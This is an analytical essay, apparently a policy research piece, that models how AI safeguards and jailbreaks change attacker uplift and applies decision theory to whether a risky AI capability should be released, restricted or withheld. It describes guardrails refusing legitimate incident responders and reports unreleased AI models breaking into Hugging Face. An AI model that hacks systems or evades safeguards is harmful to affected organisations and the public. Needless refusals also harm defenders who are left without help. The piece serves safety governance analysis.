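Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that time is the only thing the assistant changes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards get in the way. Even so, Clymer and colleagues think a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of caution.

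### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year. Eight of the attackers give up after 10 weeks and the other two after 40. Without the model, an attacker has no chance of success until week 30, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points each week after that. With the unsafeguarded model, the chance starts rising after week 5 instead.

Without the model, the impatient attackers always fail. The patient ones get 10 weeks beyond week 30, which gives each a 1% chance, so the expected number of successes is 2 × 1%, or 0.02 a year. With the unsafeguarded model, each impatient attacker has a 0.5% chance and each patient one 3.5%, so the expected number is 8 × 0.5% + 2 × 3.5%, or 0.11 a year.

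Now suppose each week of useful work requires an extra week of evasion. The impatient attackers then get only five useful weeks out of ten, so they fail again. The patient ones get 20 useful weeks and a 1.5% chance of success each, for a total of 0.03 expected successes a year. The uplift is 0.03 − 0.02, or 0.01 a year. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, that would be 10 expected deaths a year.

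The table also gives the pass-through share (q), the fraction of the unsafeguarded model's added risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

| Situation | Successes per year | Uplift | Pass-through share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.02 | None | Not applicable |
| Model without safeguards | 0.11 | 0.09 | 100% |
| One week of evasion per useful week | 0.03 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Half a week of evasion per useful week | 0.057 | 0.037 | 41% |
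| One week of evasion in total | 0.10 | 0.08 | 89% |
| A universal jailbreak that everybody can use | 0.11 | 0.09 | 100% |

Halving the effort needed to evade the safeguards nearly quadruples the uplift. Half of the increase comes from the impatient attackers, who now have some chance of success, and half from the patient ones, who get more useful weeks. So a red team that overestimates this effort by a factor of two could make the safeguards look almost four times as good as they are.

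The row for one week of evasion in total may be the most realistic, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can then work at nearly full speed. AISI's experts spent about seven hours on one biology system. Even if a novice needed a whole week, almost nine-tenths of the added risk would remain in this example. Finding the jailbreak would have to take about 20 weeks to bring uplift down to 0.01. Developers can't count on that, so a safety case of this kind depends heavily on bans and patches, which force an attacker to spend time on evasion repeatedly.

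### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if somebody releases a universal jailbreak after the model has been in use for a while. Simulated attackers start their projects at random times. When the jailbreak appears, they keep their progress and then advance as fast as someone using the model without safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the annual rate of harm rises quickly and then settles at a higher level. With the paper's example settings, the rate took three months to cross the developer's threshold.

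The imaginary developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of seeing risk climb toward the threshold. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice it and still have a month to respond. That is plenty if the jailbreak is on social media, but may not be if a few people share it privately.

The three months depend on the settings. In the worked example, suppose safeguards that cost one week per useful week fail completely, and that attempts finish evenly through the year. An attacker who was halfway through a 40-week project has done 10 useful weeks. The remaining 20 weeks all become useful, so the final chance of success is 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Across all attackers, the uplift rises like this:

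| Weeks since the jailbreak appeared | Uplift, as an annual rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.09 |

A developer with a threshold of 0.05 would have eight weeks to act. With a threshold of 0.02, it would have only two, so a one-month response would be too slow. Even with a fix after four weeks, the uplift would stay at 0.03 for another six weeks, because attackers already at work would keep what they had learned.

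Real attackers might also gain more from a short failure than they do in the simulation, which assumes that they can use only a limited number of answers a day. Someone who expects a patch could ask months' worth of questions in an afternoon and save the answers. This would work better for computer code than for laboratory work, where people can't ask about problems they haven't run into yet. A famous jailbreak might attract new attackers too, but the simulation keeps their number fixed.

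The argument fails for fast harms. If a universal jailbreak would let someone cause a disaster within days, Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response is too slow, and they leave the problem open. Much of cybersecurity may fall into this category, since an attacker might need only a few answers to produce a working exploit. Risk would then rise almost immediately from its safeguarded level to its unsafeguarded level. Cyberattacks can also take many routes, which makes it hard to write a representative set of test requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially innocent, because if attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

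### What experts have estimated

Red teams can estimate E(r), but not the number of attackers, their patience or the damage they would do. There have been too few attacks to estimate these from past cases, so a developer has to rely largely on expert judgment.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on AI and biological attacks, the largest up to that time. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

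| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows imply that precautions would cut the added risk from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, a pass-through share of about 11%. But a developer can't use that figure for its own safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the precautions included keeping the weights of frontier models private and requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The experts also had to assume that companies had anti-jailbreaking measures in place, without seeing test results for any particular system.

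Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already did. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the risk was then about 1.5%. The institute later surveyed a different panel, and its median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%. This suggests that people may not keep to their conditional forecasts once the condition is met, though it isn't a strict contradiction because the panels differed.

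*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated each input separately and then multiplied them. The inputs were the number of people with a given education, the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti considered an AI system that helped an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. Without further precautions, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were somewhat lower, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

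Righetti's estimate for the scenario with AI help is very uncertain. Its 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the top is more than 80 times the bottom.

Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, whereas Righetti assumes that AI help would double the share of capable graduates who try, from about 3 to 6 in 100 million a year. Righetti's assumption seems more plausible, because people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable. If the safeguarded model in the worked example doubled the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the uplift would be 0.04 instead of 0.01.

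### What novices achieve with a model

Some of the inputs can come from experiments. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then measure how often each group succeeds. The two success rates correspond roughly to p_pre and p_none.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found little difference between novices with and without access to language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through harmless tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off. In that group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without models.

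So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success. People with models did get further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the steps into one project, so neither group's success rate can be used directly as the chance that an attack succeeds.

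The result is also a reason for caution about expert estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast among 77 forecasters and experts was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, participants lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts had underestimated how quickly models would improve on a virology test but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory, so a developer can't correct expert estimates by shifting them all in the same direction.

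A later look at the transcripts suggests that the trial understates what current models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having asked for the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate 41%, a decent result for beginners. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 result therefore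 gives developers little reassurance about releasing a model now.

Models help novices much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a more skilled user might have gained more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a safety case that covers only novices could miss the people who gain most.

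Almost 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. For questions like theirs, evading the safeguards took almost no effort. Developers allow many such answers on purpose, but an uplift model should still include the help attackers get from them.

A third kind of study tests planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them from Amazon, asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a language model from the start, some never had one, and some wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan estimated its chance of success. That estimate is close to what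 the uplift model needs, though a good plan on paper may still fail in practice. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks, so a developer should estimate uplift separately for each kind of weapon.

The result also depends on what the novices in the comparison group can use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices using its new model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of novices using only the internet. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection treated it as one input among several.

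Using a rival's model as the baseline can make a release look harmless while the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose that in the worked example a rival's freely available model lets attackers start succeeding after week 15. Expected successes without the new model would then rise from 0.02 to 0.05 a year. If the new model's safeguards add a week of effort for each useful week, it would help attackers less than the rival's model would. They would choose the rival's, and the new model's uplift would be about zero. The equations would give a negative uplift because they assume that attackers keep using the safeguarded model even when they have a better option.

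### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Whether the model is helpful depends on what the developer wants to use it for.

The risk model is most useful for comparing safeguards. If the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same with and without the AI model, both cancel out of the pass-through share, q. In the worked example, q is 11% whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. A developer can therefore learn which of two safeguard systems would prevent more harm without estimating either quantity, and these are the two that experts disagree about most. The developer still needs to estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, the attackers' patience and the success curves, but tests can provide at least some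 evidence on evasion effort and success.

The model is much less reliable for showing that risk is below a fixed threshold, which is what the safety case claims, because all the uncertain inputs then matter and their errors multiply. Choosing cautious values makes the developer less likely to underestimate the risk, but doubling each of five inputs makes the estimate 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. A company that regularly sees alarming estimates it doesn't believe will probably learn to ignore them.

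A committee can get around part of this by asking how high an uncertain input would have to be to change its decision. Suppose its threshold is an uplift of 0.02 successes a year. In the worked example, safeguards that take attackers one week to evade for each useful week would meet the threshold if there were no more than 20 attempts a year, while safeguards that take half a week would meet it only up to about five. If the committee is confident that there are fewer than five attempts a year, it needn't measure evasion time more precisely. If it expects 10 to 15, the decision depends on evasion time, and more red-teaming is worth the money. If its estimates run from 1 to 100, more red-teaming alone probably won't settle the question.

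## Choosing between release, limited release and withholding

A committee that can't narrow its estimates further still has to choose. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, so two committees with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions by following different rules.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It can offer this capability to everyone as a hosted service, offer it only to vetted users, or withhold it. General release would bring benefits worth 10 units a year. Without safeguards it would also add 100 units of harm a year, of which the pass-through share, q, remains once safeguards are in place. Limited release would bring only 4 units of benefit but a tenth of the harm. The yearly values are:

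- General release: 10 − 100q
- Limited release: 4 − 10q
- Withholding: 0

General and limited release are equally good when 10 − 100q = 4 − 10q, or q = 0.067. General release is worth nothing at q = 10/100 = 0.10, and limited release is worth nothing at q = 4/10 = 0.40. If the committee knew q, it would release the capability to everyone if q were below 0.067, restrict it to vetted users if q were between 0.067 and 0.40, and withhold it if q were above 0.40. The break-even point at 0.10 matters only to a company that cannot vet users.

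### Expected value

To find an option's expected value, the committee multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose its best estimate of q is 0.03 and it treats that estimate as certain. General release is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, limited release 4 − 0.3 = 3.7, and withholding 0, so the committee chooses general release.

But a best estimate leaves out the committee's doubts. Suppose its members are 90% confident that q is 0.03 but see a 10% chance that the safeguards will mostly fail and q will be 0.8. The average q is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.107. General release is worth 10 − 10.7 = −0.7, limited release is worth 4 − 1.07 = 2.93, and withholding is still worth 0. The committee now chooses limited release, although it still thinks q is probably 0.03.

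If *p* is the chance that q is 0.8, general release is worth 7 − 77*p* and limited release is worth 3.7 − 7.7*p*, so limited release is better once *p* exceeds 4.8%. A 5% chance that attackers will use a kind of attack the testers never thought of could therefore be enough to rule out general release. Limited release stays better than withholding until *p* reaches 48%.

Expected value is attractive because it weights every possibility by how likely the committee thinks it is, but the committee has to estimate those probabilities. It would release the capability to everyone if it put *p* at 4% but not if it put *p* at 6%, and nobody has the evidence to tell 4% from 6%.

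### Maximin

A committee that distrusts such numbers might say only that q is between 0.01 and 0.8. It could then use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worst case, q = 0.8, general release is worth 10 − 80 = −70 and limited release is worth 4 − 8 = −4. Withholding is worth 0 whatever q is, so the committee would withhold the capability.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Harsanyi, an economist, imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person following maximin must stay in New York, however safe flying is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi's general complaint was that people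 who follow maximin let one possibility decide everything, however improbable it is. In the release example, the committee would give up about 7 units a year even if the chance that q is 0.8 were one in a billion.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible answers, but only when its choice has nearly the same expected value as the best option. This seems to dismiss maximin too quickly in the case of safeguards. The traveler knows from the record of many flights that crashes are rare, but a release committee has no such record. The traveler also chooses to bear the risk, whereas most of the people a misused model would harm never agreed to it. Harsanyi could still reply that the committee must have some opinion about whether 0.8 is likely, and that ignoring this opinion doesn't improve the decision.

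An objection to maximin in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) bears more directly on red-teaming. Someone owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because the owner is injured. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder however many tests suggest it is sound, because a defect remains possible. A release committee that follows maximin has the same problem. If no red-team result can completely rule out q = 0.8, no result can change the committee's decision, and the company might as well not pay for the red team.

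The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under certain conditions, which Gardiner adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The deciders care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
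- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable in itself. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday case that meets the conditions. They also separate two kinds of AI capability fairly well. Help with growing a dangerous pathogen meets them, because the public loses little without it and the worst outcome of release is mass death. Help with finding software flaws fails the second condition, because defenders care a great deal about the 4 or 10 units they would gain. It is doubtful that limited release of this capability meets the third, because its worst outcome is a loss of only 4 units.

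Gardiner presents the conditions as capturing what people already think about clear cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that several practices from navigation together fit those intuitions better. It also argues that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, a company has no single scale on which to set its level of caution.

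Defenders of worst-case reasoning also disagree about why anyone should accept it. One possible reason is ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Another is risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation. The difference matters when testing improves, because an ambiguity-averse committee can become less cautious once it has reliable probabilities, while a risk-avoiding one stays cautious. Even risk-avoidance doesn't easily justify withholding in the invented example, because a committee sure of the 10% figure would have to treat it as 48% before withholding looked better than limited release.

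### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference in value between the option someone chose and the best option they could have chosen if they had known the facts. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage, who developed the rule, preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed too emotional and because people may never find out what they lost.

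If q is 0.01, the best option is general release, worth 9. If q is 0.8, the best option is withholding, worth 0.

| Option | Regret if q = 0.01 | Regret if q = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 − (−70) = 70 | 70 |
| Limited release | 9 − 3.9 = 5.1 | 0 − (−4) = 4 | 5.1 |
| Withholding | 9 − 0 = 9 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 9 |

No value of q in between produces a larger regret for any option, so the committee chooses limited release.

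Unlike maximin, this rule takes lost benefits into account, and it gives the committee a reason to test. Suppose q is either 0.01 or 0.8, and the company has a test that strong safeguards always pass and weak ones pass once in 100 tries. If the committee releases the capability to everyone after a pass and withholds it after a failure, its largest expected regret is 1% of 70, or 0.7, instead of 5.1. Savage thought the rule was useful mainly because an observation that takes little effort can often shrink the largest loss. But this plan is better than limited release only if weak safeguards pass less than about 7% of the time, and red-team results seldom support such a claim.

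Savage did not think anyone could defend the rule in every case. The book's first edition, in 1954, gave the example of an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Following the rule means flipping a coin to choose a side, although betting against obsolescence was plainly sensible. Savage found the rule acceptable when the largest loss it permits is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. Applied to the release example, that standard gives a strong reason to prefer limited release to general release (5.1 against 70) but only a weak one to prefer it to withholding (5.1 against 9).

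Another objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the company could also spend the year rebuilding its safeguards, which would be worth 6 if the current ones are weak and −1 if they are strong. The best possible value at q = 0.8 rises from 0 to 6, so the largest regret becomes 10 for limited release and 76 for general release, stays at 9 for withholding, and is 10 for rebuilding. The committee now withholds the capability, though it would have chosen limited release without the rebuilding option. A manager can use this to influence the decision by choosing which options to list.

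Savage also adapted the rule for groups whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts. Each member estimates how much each option would lose compared with the one that member thinks best, and the group picks the option whose largest estimated loss is smallest. Suppose the head of product is sure that q is 0.03 and the head of security is sure that it is 0.8. The head of security would estimate a loss of 70 from general release, and the head of product would estimate a loss of 7 from withholding. For limited release, their estimates would be 4 and 3.3, so the group would choose it. Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because one person's opinion counts as much as the opposite opinion of nine others. Members can also exaggerate their views to get their way. But a company may want one well-informed pessimist to have that much influence.

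The two cautious rules also rest on different ideas of caution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke argued in 1993 that minimax regret suits precaution better because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 1997 that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and so defended maximin. His example was a dying lake that a chemical might save, though it would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. Someone following minimax regret would add the chemical because it may be the only way to save the lake, while someone following maximin would not, because the lake might die anyway and the animals would suffer too.

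Regret also requires more information than maximin. A committee using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. To calculate regret, it has to say how much worse one outcome is than another, which means deciding how many repaired hospital systems would make up for one successful attack.

### Using a set of probabilities

A committee may know something about how likely an outcome is, but not enough to settle on one probability. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) offers a rule for this situation. It starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn tend to prefer the urn with known proportions, whichever color they bet on. No single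 probability explains this, because black and red would each need to have less than a 50% chance in the other urn.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value in the set. Suppose the committee thinks the chance that q is 0.8 rather than 0.03 is anywhere from 1% to 30%. Both forms of release are worth least at 30%, where general release is worth 7 − 23.1 = −16.1 and limited release is worth 3.7 − 2.31 = 1.39. Withholding is worth 0, so the committee chooses limited release. If the set ran up to 60%, the lowest value of limited release would be −0.92 and the committee would withhold.

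The rule is the same as expected value when the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains every probability from 0 to 100%. A committee can therefore be cautious without letting a one-in-a-billion chance determine its choice, as long as the set excludes high probabilities for remote events.

The paper's main result is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if they followed this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition is that they never object to hedging. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in the unknown urn should be at least as happy with half of each bet, which pays $50 whatever happens. The proof is a reasonable defense of the rule, but it doesn't determine which set a committee should use. A member who wants to withhold the capability can argue for a wider set, and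 it is hard to show that they are wrong.

### How the range for q decides the answer

The rules that use a range for q have the same problem. Maximin depends only on the top of the range in this example, and minimax regret depends on both ends.

| Range for q | Choice under maximin | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | General release | General release |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | Limited release | General release |
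| 0.01 to 0.30 | Limited release | Limited release |
| 0.01 to 0.80 | Withholding | Limited release |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | Withholding | Withholding |

A committee that follows maximin changes its decision if somebody moves the top of the range from 0.39 to 0.41, and no experiment could justify that precision. There is also no obvious principle for leaving out far-fetched values. If the committee includes everything it can imagine, the range goes up to 1. If it includes only what has already happened to similar models, it may leave out the failure it is worried about.

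The committee can make the argument more concrete by asking what would have to happen for q to be so high. Suppose q is 0.03 while the safeguards hold and 1 while attackers have a working universal jailbreak. For q to average 0.8 over a year, such jailbreaks would have to work for about nine and a half months. General release beats limited release only if they work for less than about two weeks a year in total, and limited release beats withholding as long as they work for less than about four and a half months. (This is slightly generous to release, because attackers keep the answers they got before a patch.)

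People who know how fast the company finds and fixes jailbreaks can argue about weeks and months much more usefully than about q. For a hosted model, nine and a half months seems very long if the jailbreak is public, but less so if a few people share it privately. The committee should set the range before it sees the red-team results, so that nobody can choose a range to suit the decision they prefer.

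### Robust decision making

Another approach is to look for an option that works well under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best option under one. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes robust decision making, a method that aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test a proposed plan in many simulated futures, identify the conditions under which it fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. In an early study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 plausible futures, without first having to agree on how likely each one was. Combining the two policies proved more robust than using either alone.

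Analysts can call a plan robust if it comes close to the best available option in most futures. But whether a plan counts as robust depends on what they count as close and how they choose the futures. The table gives the share of futures in which each option in the release example comes close to the best one, for q from 0.01 to 0.8.

| What counts as close, and how q varies | General release | Limited release | Withholding |
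|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 units, q spread evenly | 11% | 84% | 89% |
| Within 4 units, q spread evenly | 13% | 98% | 94% |
| Within 3 units, q spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 53% | 69% | 47% |

On a logarithmic scale, as many futures have q between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.05 and 0.5, so low values get more attention. Analysts who space q evenly put most of their futures above 0.4, where withholding is best. They are still assigning probabilities, because counting every future equally treats them all as equally likely.

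The method is more useful for finding weak points in a plan. Analysts who varied the payoffs as well as q would find that the case for limited release depends on assuming it carries only a tenth of the harm of full release. If thieves often took over vetted accounts and the harm were 30q instead of 10q, the largest regret for limited release would be 20, and a committee that follows minimax regret would withhold the capability. With the 90% and 10% beliefs, limited release would still have the highest expected value, but it would be only 0.79.

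The formula 4 − 10q is also too simple if vetted users get a version with weaker safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI gave Astra's full abilities to a small group including the US government and organizations responsible for critical infrastructure. The harm from such a release depends mostly on how well the company chooses and protects those users, and red-teaming the public version reveals little about that.

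Analysts who use robust decision making usually produce a plan that changes over time, with signs to watch for and a response to each. An option's value therefore depends partly on what the company can learn before it expands access.

### What refusals cost defenders

In the release example, withholding has a value of zero, and the benefits people miss when the company withholds are counted in the value of release. The company may misjudge those benefits badly because it seldom hears from the people it turned away.

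One such case became public in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's security staff had to analyze logs full of real attack commands and exploit code. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first tried leading commercial models, but the guardrails blocked their requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, which Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies as an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With it they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

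Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from telling this story. The refusals are still easy to believe, since OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6 Astra's default safeguards prevented nearly all attempts to demonstrate a flaw. The case is weaker evidence of how much such refusals set a company back, because Hugging Face's staff quickly found a model that would help. A company without their skills might have lost days.

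A hospital that discovers intruders on its network at night can't wait for a developer to vet its application. The 4 units of benefit from limited release therefore depend on how many defenders sign up before they need help.

Refusals affect general release too, because stricter safeguards lower the benefit as well as q. Suppose a stricter classifier halved q from 0.06 to 0.03 but reduced the benefit of general release from 10 to 6. The value would fall from 4 to 3. If the classifier instead halved q from 0.2 to 0.1, with the same loss of benefit, the value would rise from −10 to −4. Whether a company should tighten its safeguards therefore depends on how weak they already are, which it can't measure.

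### The risks of keeping a model inside the company

Withholding a model from the public can be valued at zero only if nothing goes wrong inside the company. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) describes a debate within both companies about whether to withhold future frontier models. It quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

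The attack on Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's point. According to Forlini, a model that OpenAI had never released played a key role in it, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. Safeguards against misuse by customers would not have prevented the attack, because no customer was involved. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards have to address risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

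Theft and misuse by employees are a weaker argument for release than they may seem. Both are possible whether or not the public has access, so as long as the company keeps using the model, the same loss applies to all three options. If that loss is 2 units a year, the value of each option falls by 2 and the break-even points do not change. The loss matters when the committee compares keeping the model with deleting it. A company can also cancel a release and keep using the model internally, so a cancellation, such as that of GPT-6.1 Astra, does not necessarily end the risk.

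Internal risks favor release if withholding makes them worse. A company that can't sell a model might use it more heavily for its own research, with fewer restrictions than customers would face. If this added 2 units of harm that limited release would avoid, withholding would be worth −2, and limited release would be the better option up to q = 0.6 instead of 0.4. A company that makes this argument should explain why it can't restrict its employees' use of the model.

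### When a rival offers the same capability

Withholding a capability prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Many arguments for release depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what exists without it. A company that withholds a capability its rivals give away may lose customers and disappoint defenders without preventing any attacks.

The argument is sound for one decision at a time, but people often apply it only to the harm and not to the benefit. A rival's model that helps attackers usually helps defenders as well. Suppose rivals already provide 80% of both the harm and the benefit. General release is then worth 2 − 20q and limited release 0.8 − 2q. The three break-even points stay at 0.067, 0.10 and 0.40, so the right choice for any given q is the same, although the decision matters less.

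A rival's model makes release more attractive only if it replaces a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If it replaces 80% of the harm but 40% of the benefit, general release is worth 6 − 20q and limited release 2.4 − 2q. The break-even point between them rises to q = 0.20, and withholding is never the best choice. This could happen if attackers readily switch to an unsafeguarded model while hospitals and banks refuse to use it, but a company should have evidence that both groups would behave this way. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM 5.2 without much trouble, and attackers could have done the same.

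Several developers' frameworks take marginal risk into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if doing so would not meaningfully add to overall risk. It must also rigorously confirm what the rival has done, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2025 policy, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. In Meta's 2025 framework, the risk thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

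Critics can object that such clauses let each developer justify a release by pointing to the previous one. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the risk of a serious attack by 10% over what was already available. Each developer might honestly judge that 10% is not a meaningful increase, but together the ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The problem is worse when two companies release at about the same time. If either model alone would give attackers everything they need, each company can truthfully say that withholding its own would prevent nothing. By that reasoning neither company adds risk, yet attackers get the capability. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes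 no difference by itself.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps somewhat, because it prevents companies from undercutting one another without limit. But it still allows a careful company to weaken its safeguards until they are just above those of the most careless one, which may be very weak. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of two leading models for under $300 each, so a company could easily have found a weak rival to cite.

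A stricter company could measure the risk it adds against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any developer released a model of this kind. Everyone could then see the cumulative increase. But a company that used only this baseline might withhold a capability that is already widely available, which would help nobody. It makes more sense to publish both the cumulative and marginal figures and base the decision on the marginal one. Regulators who want to limit the total risk need the cumulative figure, because no single company's decision controls the total.

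The kind of rival the company cites also matters. Once a model's weights are public, attackers can keep using it indefinitely because nobody can take the weights back. A rival that hosts its model can fix its safeguards within days, and a company that lowered its own in response may then have the weakest on the market.

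## Releasing in stages

The invented company in the previous section chose one option for the whole year. It could instead begin with a limited release and decide later whether to open the capability to everyone. Weak safeguards do less harm while few people have access, and the company can use this stage to learn whether its safeguards are weak.

Limiting harm in the early stages conflicts with learning how attackers would use the model. The safest users to admit first are security teams and established companies, which have little reason to misuse a model and a lot to lose if they do. For the same reason, their use reveals very little about what attackers would do. If 50 such organizations use a model for three months and nothing goes wrong, that is mostly evidence that the developer chose trustworthy organizations.

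### What perfect information would be worth

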